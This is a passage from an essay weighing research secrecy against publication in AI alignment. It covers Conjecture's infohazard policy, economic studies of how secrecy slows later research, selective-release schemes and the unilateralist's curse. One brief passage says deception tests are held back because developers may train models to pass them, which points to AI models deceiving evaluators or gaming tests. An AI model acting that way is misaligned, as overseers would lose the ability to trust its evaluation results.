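Giving one person access to everything helped staff know whom to ask, and it meant that whoever ran the company would know everything it was working on and everything it had chosen not to work on. But readers of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* on LessWrong soon pointed out problems with the arrangement.

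One reader, who worked at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, expected the coordinator to become a bottleneck, because a person with power over many projects who isn't in daily contact with them tends to slow them all down. Researchers might lose months by putting off bringing in a useful colleague because Leahy was busy. The reader suggested deadlines: a same-day answer on whether someone may hear about a private project, two days for adding a collaborator to a secret one, and five working days for an opinion on changing a project's level. The reader also suggested that the outside reviewers agree in advance to answer within a month or so, because outsiders are nearly always slow.

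The same reader thought the arrangement would be bad for Leahy himself, because no one else at the company would know all the secrets, and it's very hard to make strategic decisions with nobody to talk to about them. The reader suggested letting a second person know everything. By the company's own calculation, this would slightly raise the risk of a leak, but that seems worth accepting to have somebody who can notice the chief executive's mistakes.

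Another reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people know it, because they all have to agree. By the table above, if each person would independently approve a release with a probability of 90%, five people would all approve 59% of the time and 30 people only 4% of the time. The most widely known secrets are therefore the hardest to release with permission, even though they are also the most likely to leak. This reader wanted a rule that became stricter more slowly as the group grew. The reader from Lightcone preferred to have one person own the decision, or to require a certain number of people to block a release.

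Requiring a unanimous vote to publish stops the member least worried about harm, who may be wrong, from publishing alone. It also lets the most worried member block publication, even if that member is wrong. Conjecture seems to have considered wrongly withholding research much less harmful than wrongly publishing it, since the team can always vote again, though other alignment researchers have to wait in the meantime.

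### Living with secrets

Conjecture was unusually frank that its secrecy rules could strain its staff. Most of them were young, many were immigrants, and most relied on colleagues for the bulk of their social life. Colleagues talk a lot about work, so someone on a secret project would lose a good part of that conversation. Conjecture worried that a stressed or lonely person was more likely to reveal secrets.

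Conjecture listed circumstances that would raise the risk: a person works mainly on secret projects, a project runs for a long time, the work is frightening (whether or not obviously so), or the person's trusted friends do not know the secret. Personality and life circumstances also mattered. It considered giving everyone some work they could discuss, and adding a trusted person to a project who would offer emotional support and know the project's outline but not the technical details. Two employees volunteered as confidants. None of this was binding, and in the same passage Conjecture wrote that it should generally avoid employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets. An employee who was struggling might well decide not to say so after reading that.

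The advice also covered private life. Staff should not tell their romantic partners the secret, because everyone on the project would then have to rely on everyone else's partner to keep it. If someone asked directly whether the policy existed, staff should answer honestly, but they should usually steer the conversation away before the question came up. This is difficult to do well, and a commenter suggested that staff rehearse approved statements instead of working out on the spot what an answer might reveal.

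Conjecture had a good argument that a written policy could make secrecy less of a burden. Without one, people who want to keep something quiet have to negotiate and justify it each time, and may seem unfriendly or self-important. Under the policy, a junior engineer might know things that a senior one didn't, but access to secrets was not supposed to be a sign of status.

Enforcement was weaker than the threat of dismissal suggests, because Conjecture could dismiss only its own employees and the policy also covered collaborators and people at other organisations. For trust between organisations, Conjecture relied mostly on the permanent damage that leaking would do to a person's reputation, which it thought was enough in a field as small as alignment then was. But this works only if someone can identify the leaker, and when a finding turns up at another company a year later, often no one can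 tell whether it was leaked or rediscovered independently. Conjecture also designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies for later policies.

### What became of the policy

Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter with the whole staff and promised to write better guidelines for choosing a project's secrecy level after a few months of using the policy. A reader asked for a public report after six months but noted that the report itself might leak something. Conjecture does not appear to have published figures on how many projects it kept secret or how many it later released, so it is hard to say how well the rules worked.

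A shortened version on Conjecture's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the original date and most of the rules, including the unanimous votes and the default of secrecy for anything that might advance capabilities. It omits the promise of better guidelines without adding any guidelines. It also omits the names of the possible outside reviewers, although the section on violations still refers to a list of trusted sources.

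Conjecture hoped that others would adopt similar policies. It later said that many people had voiced support but no other organisation had publicly committed to such a policy.

Conjecture still published research under these rules. The AI Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* page lists mechanistic interpretability and new ways of reasoning about language models among the company's first research directions, and Conjecture's public posts include a study of LayerNorm, a standard component of those models. In 2023 the company turned to "cognitive emulation", a proposal to build AI systems that reason in humanlike ways people can follow. People who judged its research that year had to allow for work they couldn't see, which might have been better or worse than the published work.

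Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, reported that the company had grown from seven to 20 people and had built state-of-the-art language models. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, as its US director. The published policy sets no expiry date for secrets and does not cover the company's closure. If its rules still hold, releasing a secret project requires the agreement of everyone who worked on it, including people who have since left for other jobs.

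## The case for publishing by default, and what secrecy costs research progress

People who favour publishing by default put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a result private, whereas Conjecture's rules put it on whoever wanted to publish. They accept that a few findings may be too dangerous to release, but think advocates of secrecy underestimate how much it slows alignment research.

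### Why a small field needs its papers

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) sets out the basic case for publishing, although Hobbhahn and Chan favour selective release. It argues that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people combining different approaches, which is difficult if they can't read each other's work. Private documents circulate among people who already know each other, so newcomers miss them. Newcomers also need publications to get noticed by employers, and academics need them for their careers. Papers at machine learning conferences attract people who had never heard of the field. Researchers who expect to publish also take more care to check and explain their findings.

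Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wants the field to become large, with much of the work done in universities and outside the alignment community. He accepts that some people who join will be excited about making AI more capable, and considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He expects interpretability to help both alignment and capabilities once it works well, and to be far better on balance than most capabilities research. If it never works well, he thinks people should give up on it anyway.

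Nanda would still ask whether a result directly helps capability researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models. But he thinks the choice of project matters more, because research that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another contributor, also thought people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. This advice is hard to follow if Lucius was right that alignment and capabilities need the same understanding, since the most valuable projects would then be risky too. Nanda makes an exception for superposition, the way a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. He thinks understanding it is well worth whatever it adds to capabilities.

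A contributor identified only as Richard would publish almost all interpretability work. He ranks the danger of publishing it so low among things to worry about that he suspects people who object are following a moral rule instead of estimating the effects. He would rather people thought about the effective altruism movement's relationship to AI companies. However, his answer is only a few sentences long and gives no estimate of the effects.

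A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued that it would be an improvement if some machine learning academics switched to interpretability, even though they would probably pick topics that also help capabilities. These academics will publish something whatever alignment researchers do, and many of them now publish work on capabilities. Another commenter warned that capability researchers will give the most prestige to the work that helps them most, so a field whose researchers want their respect may drift towards that work.

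### When the smaller field gains more

Leake thinks publishing favours capabilities because the larger field can do more with what it reads. Ryan, in his reply to her, and a commenter in the interpretability debate both drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. The commenter argued that, because so few people work on interpretability, a published result should add proportionally much more to their progress than to progress on capabilities.

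This is right if the result saves each field a fixed amount of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, and either field would need one researcher-year to find the result itself. Publishing it then adds 1% to a year's output in alignment and 0.1% in capabilities.

But some results save time for everyone who uses them. If a tool makes each researcher 2% more productive, it adds 2% to the output of both fields, because the field with ten times the output also has ten times as many users. The smaller field no longer gains a larger percentage. If the tool helps a capability researcher three times as much as an alignment researcher, capabilities speed up three times as much as alignment.

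| Published result (all numbers invented) | Work saved in alignment | Work saved in capabilities | Alignment speeds up by | Capabilities speed up by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact equally useful to both fields | 1 researcher-year | 1 researcher-year | 1% | 0.1% |
| A fact 30 times as useful to capabilities | 1 researcher-year | 30 researcher-years | 1% | 3% |
| A tool that saves everyone 2% of their time | 2 researcher-years | 20 researcher-years | 2% | 2% |
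| A tool that saves alignment researchers 2% and capability researchers 6% | 2 researcher-years | 60 researcher-years | 2% | 6% |

With fields of these sizes, publishing a single fact favours alignment as long as it saves capabilities researchers less than ten times as much work as it saves alignment researchers. But publishing a tool that everybody uses favours whichever field gains more per person. Equal speed-ups don't change which field finishes first, but they leave less time for things that don't speed up with the research, such as legislation.

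People in the debate could only guess how much capability researchers gain from interpretability. Two commenters argued about the work of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher whose articles appear in many machine learning courses. One thought good engineers would name some of his articles among the ten best things to read to get better at their job, but would bet on this only at favourable odds of two to one. The other expected them to list advice on debugging and software libraries instead.

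Casper pointed out that many techniques for making a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task, and he thought it might be especially important to publish these. Capability researchers have little reason to copy such a technique, but a company that used it for safety would have to accept a weaker model.

The average result may also be a poor guide to the most important ones. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to have most of the impact, as happened with the original paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Publishing five minor results without doing harm therefore doesn't show that publishing a major one would be harmless. But the benefits to alignment are just as unevenly spread, so a rule that withholds every potentially major finding would also withhold the ones that alignment researchers need most.

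### Tools that improve with use

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. He acknowledged that sharing insights less widely has "real research costs". The LessWrong user 1a3orn replied that people underestimate these costs when they think of interpretability as mostly theory. If interpretability needs only one big insight, a small group may be able to find it in private without losing much.

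1a3orn thinks that interpretability is partly about building useful software, and that technology improves because people use it. Early cars, for example, needed many small changes to become today's cars. His closest comparison is PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. Thousands of people have complained about such libraries, corrected a line of the instructions or rewritten whole parts of the code. He imagines an interpretability library that every PyTorch user also uses, which a closed group could hardly produce.

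He expected such tools to advance capabilities and was willing to accept that. He would rather have tools that everyone used to look inside their models, and AI capabilities six months further ahead in five years' time, than have neither. Six months is a tenth of five years, so if what matters is whether alignment or capabilities finishes first, the tools must speed up alignment by more than a tenth to be worth it.

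Most users of 1a3orn's library would be capability researchers, so the small size of the alignment field doesn't support his argument. The argument works only if they use the library in ways that make AI safer, by noticing what is going on inside their models and building ones people can understand. Hobbhahn and Chan doubt this would last, because they think developers would soon modify an interpretable design by trial and error until it was hard to interpret again. A commenter also objected that someone could build AGI from well-understood parts and still not understand the AGI.

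1a3orn admitted that he might be wrong to think of interpretability this way and that it must involve some insights as well as tools. His argument also barely applies to theory like MIRI's, which gave outsiders no software to use and improve.

### Research that people avoid

Secrecy may also affect which research people choose to do. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, the LessWrong author 307th argues that alignment researchers have become so afraid of speeding up AI that they avoid useful work and hesitate to publish the work they do.

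307th doesn't object in principle to slowing AI down, but thinks it matters who slows down. A government can restrict everyone, and the leading companies could agree on a pause. In 307th's view, when individuals hold back their work, AI arrives slightly later at best, the people building the most powerful systems never see the alignment research, and alignment researchers stop talking freely to each other. Since nobody can build an aligned general intelligence without knowing how to build a general intelligence, 307th also expects promising alignment work to bear on capabilities. Researchers who avoid everything that might help capabilities will therefore avoid the work most likely to succeed.

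Soares had noticed a similar habit of avoidance at MIRI and hoped that privacy would fix it. 307th quotes someone who had worked on MIRI's research and thought its secrecy had gone too far. The worry was that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. In retrospect, this person thought there had not been enough evidence for that worry and that they "should have shared more".

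307th supports the claim of paralysis mostly with quotations from people urging caution, and does not count abandoned projects. But others have noticed the same thing among beginners. Nanda often sees newcomers without a mentor who are very stressed about accidentally helping capabilities. He thinks they should "chill out", because an unmentored first project probably won't produce good research, let alone a real advance in capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan give much the same advice and suggest that anyone still worried should ask a more experienced researcher.

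Someone who replied at length to 307th considered keeping quiet a clear win when a researcher has an idea that, if right, people will have to discover on the way to AGI. The researcher can keep thinking about it privately and discuss it openly once somebody else has published it. But other alignment researchers can't use the idea in the meantime, and if it comes out only when AGI is close, they may have little time left to use it.

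307th answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines altogether. This position is more extreme than publishing by default, which still lets a researcher withhold a specific result. As the other writer noted, some actions speed up AI a great deal while hardly helping safety, and a researcher who never asks about timelines can't recognise them.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

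These arguments rely on guesses about how much secrecy holds back research. Economists have measured this in other fields, where they know when secrecy began and ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied American inventions that the government kept secret during the Second World War. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order applicants not to disclose an invention if doing so might endanger public safety or defence. It issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering inventions as different as radar and synthetic materials, and withheld the patents while the orders were in force. Eventually, applicants who broke the rules risked two years in prison. At the end of November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

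Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents directly with public ones would be misleading. Gross instead used the mass release, which meant that an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only some months. If secrecy discourages later work, the effect should have been larger for the inventions from 1940. He compared each year's secret patents with public patents of the same type from that year.

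Among firms that had no contracts for war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared in citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross interprets this as a "lost generation" of inventions. People returned to the secret technologies after the war, but some of the early work that would have built on them was missing. Firms that had received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other areas, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

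Gross found no such loss of citations for firms that had war research contracts. These firms could ask for permission to tell military suppliers about a secret invention, which may explain the difference. But they also had the government as a customer, which may explain part of it.

Gross could use citations only from 1947 onwards, and patent examiners, not inventors, added most of them. A citation therefore shows that someone later invented something similar, but not that they had read the earlier patent. Besides hiding information, a secrecy order denied the firm its patent and could keep the invention off the market, so some firms may have lost interest because they couldn't make money from it.

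The policy did seem to keep the inventions secret. Gross tracked new technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books and other patents jumped only after the secrecy ended.

### Celera's genes and DuPont's mice

Around 2000, two groups were sequencing the human genome. The public Human Genome Project released its data within a day of producing it. Celera, a private company, let anyone view its data and let academics use it freely for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project resequenced it, and the project had resequenced all of them by 2003. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) used this change in access to study 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first.

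By 2009, these genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals were using about 3% of these genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others. Celera's terms don't explain all of this gap, because the public project had deliberately targeted some genes of known medical importance and left Celera with less promising ones.

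Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Judging by earlier research, the 2002 group did not appear more promising. Overall, she concluded that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. Once the 2003 genes were free, researchers published about as much new work on them each year as on the 2002 genes, but knowledge of what the 2003 genes do never caught up. The data were consistent with one extra year of restrictions causing the permanent loss of one year of research.

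Williams did not try to judge whether Celera was bad for science overall. Competition from Celera may have sped up the public project, which would have let all genome research start earlier.

DuPont controlled the techniques that scientists used to genetically engineer certain laboratory mice, and it set strict conditions on academic use. In the late 1990s, two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health gave academics free licences and ended DuPont's claims on their future discoveries. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research on these mice with research on mice the agreements didn't affect. According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on the unaffected mice. Much of the new work came from researchers who had not used the mice before and from people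 trying a wider range of ideas.

### What carries over to alignment research

Restrictions on using Celera's genes and DuPont's mice reduced later research even though scientists could read about both. Withholding an alignment result is a more severe restriction, because outsiders may not know the result exists. The growth in new kinds of mouse research is also relevant because alignment researchers still disagree about which approaches might work. An organisation that keeps a result private can share it with people it expects to find it useful, but it will miss researchers it doesn't know about.

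The percentages are harder to apply to alignment research. These studies compare restricted inventions, genes and mice with unrestricted ones. If scientists avoided Celera's genes and studied others instead, the study would show a loss even though the total amount of research stayed the same. The restricted results were also finished products that people could build on immediately. Soares may have been right that outsiders would get less out of MIRI's half-formed ideas.

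Still, even a fairly small loss could be serious. In the hypothetical example used earlier to test Leake's argument, withholding stopped being worthwhile if it slowed alignment by more than about 8%. If secrecy reduced the output of alignment research by 20%, the low end of Williams's estimate, alignment would arrive four years after AGI instead of two.

Another, more basic difference is that economists usually count later research as a benefit, while in the dispute over alignment, some of it is the harm that people want to prevent. If secrecy reduces everyone's use of a result by a quarter, it reduces this harm as well. So the studies show that secrecy can substantially reduce later research, but they can't show that publishing would help alignment more than capabilities.

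Delays may also do more harm in alignment research than they did in biology. When the restrictions on a gene or a mouse ended, scientists could carry on with the work, and a disease was still worth understanding a year late. Alignment researchers may not get that extra year if AGI comes first.

### Reuse and duplication in alignment research

RLHF is the clearest case of other groups building on published alignment work. In interpretability, Olah's studies of image models showed how a network combines simple features, such as edges, into more complex ones. A commenter in the 2023 debate observed that people now often describe features in language models in the same terms.

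Capability researchers also reuse such work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford's website, gives the example of attention, the mechanism that selects which parts of a text a language model draws on. Researchers across the field have studied its oddities, including "attention sinks", places in the text that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason. According to the essay, this has led to many fundamental improvements. The essay counts rather informal experiments as interpretability, so someone with a narrower definition would give it less credit. It presents the improvements as a point in favour of interpretability, but Leake would see them as a reason not to publish the research.

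Duplication caused by secrecy is much harder to document than reuse of published work. A group that repeats MIRI's abandoned work probably won't find out, and MIRI may not either. Organisations with private results could make duplication easier to study by recording when someone else publishes the same thing. They could release this list without revealing anything still secret, and it would also show how long their secrets usually last.

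## The case for releasing findings to chosen readers

A researcher with a sensitive result can also share it with only some people. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed this for interpretability. Under their plan, which they call differential publishing, researchers publish low-risk work widely but show findings that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first. This lets some alignment researchers outside the team use a dangerous finding, which they couldn't do if the team kept it secret.

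### A ladder of audiences

Hobbhahn and Chan point out that "publishing" can mean reaching very different audiences. They list four, from the smallest to the largest:

- *A private document.* The researcher sends a draft to a few people who would benefit from it and whom she trusts to keep it confidential.
- *LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum.* Anyone can read these sites, but Hobbhahn and Chan think that no other public venue has such a high proportion of readers who care about alignment.
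- *arXiv, the site where AI researchers post their papers.* Academics rarely count a blog post as research, however good it is, so a paper has to appear here at the very least.
- *A major conference.* This earns the most respect from academics and has the most mixed readership.

Work can also reach a much larger audience than its author planned. Neel Nanda's study of grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, spread among academics because his Twitter thread about it went viral.

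The right audience depends on the project. Hobbhahn and Chan worry most about basic insights into how networks work, because these could change how developers design and train them. They worry less about probing, a technique for detecting whether a network represents a given concept, and hardly at all about another example of a known phenomenon. They also support limited release for a reason unrelated to capabilities. Researchers should keep some tests for deception in reserve, they argue, because developers may train models to pass the published ones.

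Proponents of selective release expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so only a few publication decisions would need this much care. A breakthrough on superposition, for example, might make a language model's computations far easier to understand, but it might also make such models ten times cheaper to run. These findings are hard to recognise in time. Induction heads are components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, and two papers on improving capabilities have already cited Anthropic's work on them as a core motivation.

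The proposal also assumes that a small circle can get much of the benefit. Hobbhahn and Chan think that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, and that the other benefits of publishing are vaguer or mostly help the researcher's career. The evidence from DuPont's mice is less encouraging, because much of the new work there came from researchers who had not used the mice before and whom a scientist choosing 20 readers would probably not have thought of.

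### When a small circle does better than publication

Publishing a hypothetical finding would bring an alignment benefit of 10 and a capability harm of 8, for a net gain of 2. Showing it only to 20 well-chosen readers would bring a benefit of 4, and no harm unless one of them leaked it.

If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The expected harm is 18% of 8, or about 1.5, so the circle is worth 2.5 and does better than publication. If each reader's chance is 3%, the chance of at least one leak is 46% and the expected harm is about 3.6. The circle is then worth only about 0.4, which is less than publication. The two options are equally good when each reader's chance is about 1.4%. Conjecture used the same kind of arithmetic to justify keeping secrets from its own staff.

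The answer also depends on how harmful the finding is. The table keeps the benefits the same and changes only the harm:

| Capability harm if the finding gets out | Publish | Circle of 20, each 1% likely to leak | Circle of 20, each 3% likely to leak | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 12 | −2 | 1.8 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 25 | −15 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 0 |

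With the more reliable readers, sharing with the circle is the best choice for any harm between about 7 and 22. With the less reliable readers, it is never the best choice, because publishing is better if the harm is below 10 and telling nobody is better if it is above that. So, at least with these numbers, sharing with a circle makes sense only if the researcher can find reliable readers.

The example assumes for simplicity that a leak brings all of the harm and none of the benefit. This is roughly what happens if a reader tells a friend at an AI company and the company uses the idea without telling anyone, although one company might do less harm than a whole industry. If the leak makes the finding public, alignment researchers everywhere can use it too, and the outcome is the same as if the team had published. For the finding with a harm of 8, releasing it to the circle is then worth between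 2 and 4 however likely a leak is, so only the delay could make this worse than publication. Quiet leaks to AI companies are therefore a bigger problem for selective release than public leaks are.

### Soares's closed network

A researcher who follows Hobbhahn and Chan has to choose a new group of readers for each sensitive finding. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares supported a permanent network of people from different organisations who would share their research freely with each other and commit not to use it to advance capabilities. In his statement for Hobbhahn and Chan, he added that the commitment would last until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

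He did not want interpretability researchers to stop publishing immediately. In 2023 he guessed that they were not close to any insight that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would stop a young field from growing. But he expected that if the field succeeded, it would find serious capability improvements before it learned enough to prevent a disaster, so researchers would have to start working in private before it found them.

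Unlike Conjecture's staff, members of such a network wouldn't need permission for every conversation. But Soares wanted the community to be large, which makes leaks more likely. If 200 members each independently have a 1% chance of leaking a particular finding, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them leaks it.

Soares did not say who would decide on membership. A discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal shows how hard that decision would be. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic published more interpretability research than anyone else and had not committed to avoiding capabilities advances. Another replied that Anthropic's interpretability team was not trying to advance capabilities. The first commenter thought that an organisation's incentives predict behaviour better than a team's intentions do, and that researchers want to produce work that excites the people around them.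 Admitting the team might let the network's findings reach the rest of the company, but leaving it out would exclude some of the people best able to use them.

Enforcement is difficult too. A confidentiality agreement can forbid members from sharing what they know, but Soares also wanted them not to *use* it to advance capabilities. A member who later takes a job at an AI company can't forget what she has learned. It may influence which experiments she tries even if she means to keep her promise, and nobody else could easily tell.

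Soares also didn't explain how an unknown researcher would get in. Members would tend to invite people they already trusted, and a newcomer usually earns that trust by publishing. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal was about to publish an interpretability paper that he thought might be sensitive. He offered to send it to "that google doc group" first, but he didn't know anyone to send it to and needed someone to give him a link.

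Commenters tried to fill some of these gaps. One suggested confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, standard security levels and a forum off the public internet. This commenter accepted that the arrangements would slow research and hoped somebody would start testing them straight away. Another imagined a version of arXiv or LessWrong where authors choose who can see their work and readers sign a promise not to use it to advance capabilities without permission, but could not quite picture it working.

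### An access scheme from biology

Biologists now have a scheme with most of these parts. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. They wanted other scientists to be able to check and extend the work without giving instructions to anyone who wanted to poison people. According to The Tech (2025), the journal *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study.

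Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution that *Science* accepted in 2025. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Any researcher can apply to IBBIS by stating her identity, affiliation and intended use. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves the application, she signs an agreement with confidentiality terms before she receives anything. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and the scheme provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

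A scientist can therefore apply without knowing anyone on the team, and a third party decides.

The scheme would be harder to use for alignment research. The IBBIS committee tries to admit legitimate scientists and keep out people who want to hurt someone. An engineer who wants to make language models cheaper to train is a legitimate scientist with a respectable employer and would easily pass such a check. A committee for alignment findings would have to judge what applicants, and perhaps their employers, would later do with the knowledge. Refusing colleagues on those grounds would also cause more resentment than refusing someone suspected of planning an attack.

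### Research that may not be worth doing

In his statement for Hobbhahn and Chan, Stephen Casper advised that people should often avoid work too risky to publish, because others may misuse or copy the results. Following this advice would make many of these precautions unnecessary. He allowed for exceptions, such as work that helps more cautious AI developers compete. He also thought that anyone who does risky research should have no financial stake in its outcome, which would rule out AI company employees who own shares in their employer.

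The invented example gives some support to Casper. It values telling nobody at zero, which assumes that no one on the team leaks the finding. Suppose each of the team's five members has a 3% chance of leaking it, and a leak would cause a harm of 25. The expected harm is then about 3.5 even if the team decides to tell nobody. Unless the team gains more than 3.5 from using the finding itself, it would have been better not to look for it.

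However, a team often learns that a project is dangerous only by doing it. Avoiding risky projects also doesn't stop less careful people from working on them. A commenter on Soares's post similarly argued that the people who hold back from capabilities research will be the ones who worry about alignment, so the most advanced systems would come from teams that expect greater capability to solve alignment automatically.

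Casper's advice works best when a safer project would do almost as much for alignment. If no such project exists, sharing the findings with a small, reliable group may still be better than giving up the research.

### The unilateralist's curse

Each new reader is also another person who may, with good intentions, make the findings public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this is a problem even in a group of careful and unselfish people. If any one of them can release the findings, the decision falls to whoever views release most favourably, and that person is likely to have underestimated the harm or overestimated the benefit.

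If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If five people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a finding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This can happen even if nobody in the group is biased or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues also give a version in which everyone estimates the value of the release with a random error. If the harm from release equals the typical size of that error, one person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about half.

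One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples comes from nuclear physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which made an enormously powerful bomb possible. He decided to tell no one, and other physicists may well have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak, but they use the case to show how one person's change of mind can reveal what many people have kept secret.

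A group might try to solve the problem by letting any member block a release. This produces the opposite error, since the decision now falls to whoever has the *least* favourable view. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse with the sign reversed, and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The table shows what happens when five people each judge wrongly 10% of the time:

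| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful finding | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one person can block it | 0.001% | 41% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The second row covers Conjecture's rule that every member of a project must agree to publish. This rule makes sense if a wrong release is very much worse than a wrong refusal. Otherwise, a majority vote does far better. But the low figures for majority voting also depend on members making their errors independently, and alignment researchers who read the same forums and learned from the same few people may easily make the same mistakes.

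People who hold the same finding can vote on releasing it only if they know about each other. Five organisations might discover the same thing separately, and asking whether others had found it would reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position imagine a vote and release the finding only if they think a majority would agree. They also suggest setting a higher standard for release when more people could act. With some simplifying assumptions, they calculate that two people should each wait until the release looks beneficial by about half the typical error in their estimates, and four people until it looks beneficial by the full typical error.

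Careful people may already do something like this. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse only affects people who act naively on their own opinion. A more thoughtful person will notice that her choice matters only if nobody else releases the finding. If the other four have looked at it and kept quiet, they probably thought it harmful. If each of the five is right 90% of the time, and the finding was as likely to be good as bad, then with one opinion in favour and four against, she is 729 times more likely to be wrong than right. But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays quiet, and their silence no longer reveals what they think. The essay concludes that people in this position should only sometimes release a finding that looks good to them. This reduces the curse without removing it, and majority voting still does much better.

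*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper that their principle could have required Galileo to stop. The essay favours arguing about specific harms over appealing to a general rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that scientists now win prizes for being first and original, so the old pressure to conform may be too weak to offset the curse. They accept that their principle would make matters worse in a group already too inclined towards inaction. Alignment researchers may be such a group, if 307th is right about how afraid they are of advancing capabilities.

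### Deferring to other people's fears

Alignment researchers have discussed a norm of keeping quiet about anything a colleague tells you and considers hazardous to spread, even if you think the fear is absurd. Researchers disagree deeply about what is dangerous, and nobody knows whose view is right. If everyone repeated whatever seemed harmless to them, truly dangerous findings would get out too, or people would confide only in those who already agreed with them.

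The norm lets you discuss an idea if you already knew it or later discover it yourself, so a stranger can't stop you from talking about something you already know by declaring it hazardous. One suggested refinement is a time limit, so that if you would have found the idea yourself within a week, the colleague who shared it can ask for only a week of silence.

A critic objected that the norm seemed to give a say to people who had nothing to do with the research. If Alice tells you about her work and Bob considers it dangerous, why should Bob decide whether you can discuss it? The veto problem gets worse as more people can object. If 50 researchers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly considering a harmless finding hazardous, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will.

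The proposer then clarified that only the fears of the person who told you count, so Bob has no say. This removes most of the problem but leaves little new in the proposal, because the critic already agreed that people should keep a secret when the person who shared it asks them to. The escape clause also has a weakness, because hearing an idea may lead you to research that produces it again, and you may then sincerely believe you found it independently.

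### Selective release in 2025 and 2026

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has made differential publishing its official policy. Hobbhahn, then its director, helped draft an early version. That version used the same three levels as Conjecture (secret, private and public), and the director set the level after consulting whoever proposed the project. Apollo Research planned to widen access in small steps and promised to actively try to publish everything it considered safe. For high-stakes experiments on dangerous capabilities, it would consult outside experts rather than decide alone.

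Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) keeps the main rule that every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to make the case. This makes selective release hard to distinguish from keeping research private by default, and the difference depends on how often projects are later shared more widely. Apollo also has a commercial reason for caution, because it handles the secrets of the companies whose models it tests. Its early policy suggested hiding a model's origin even from its own researchers, who would see only a label such as "model 1".

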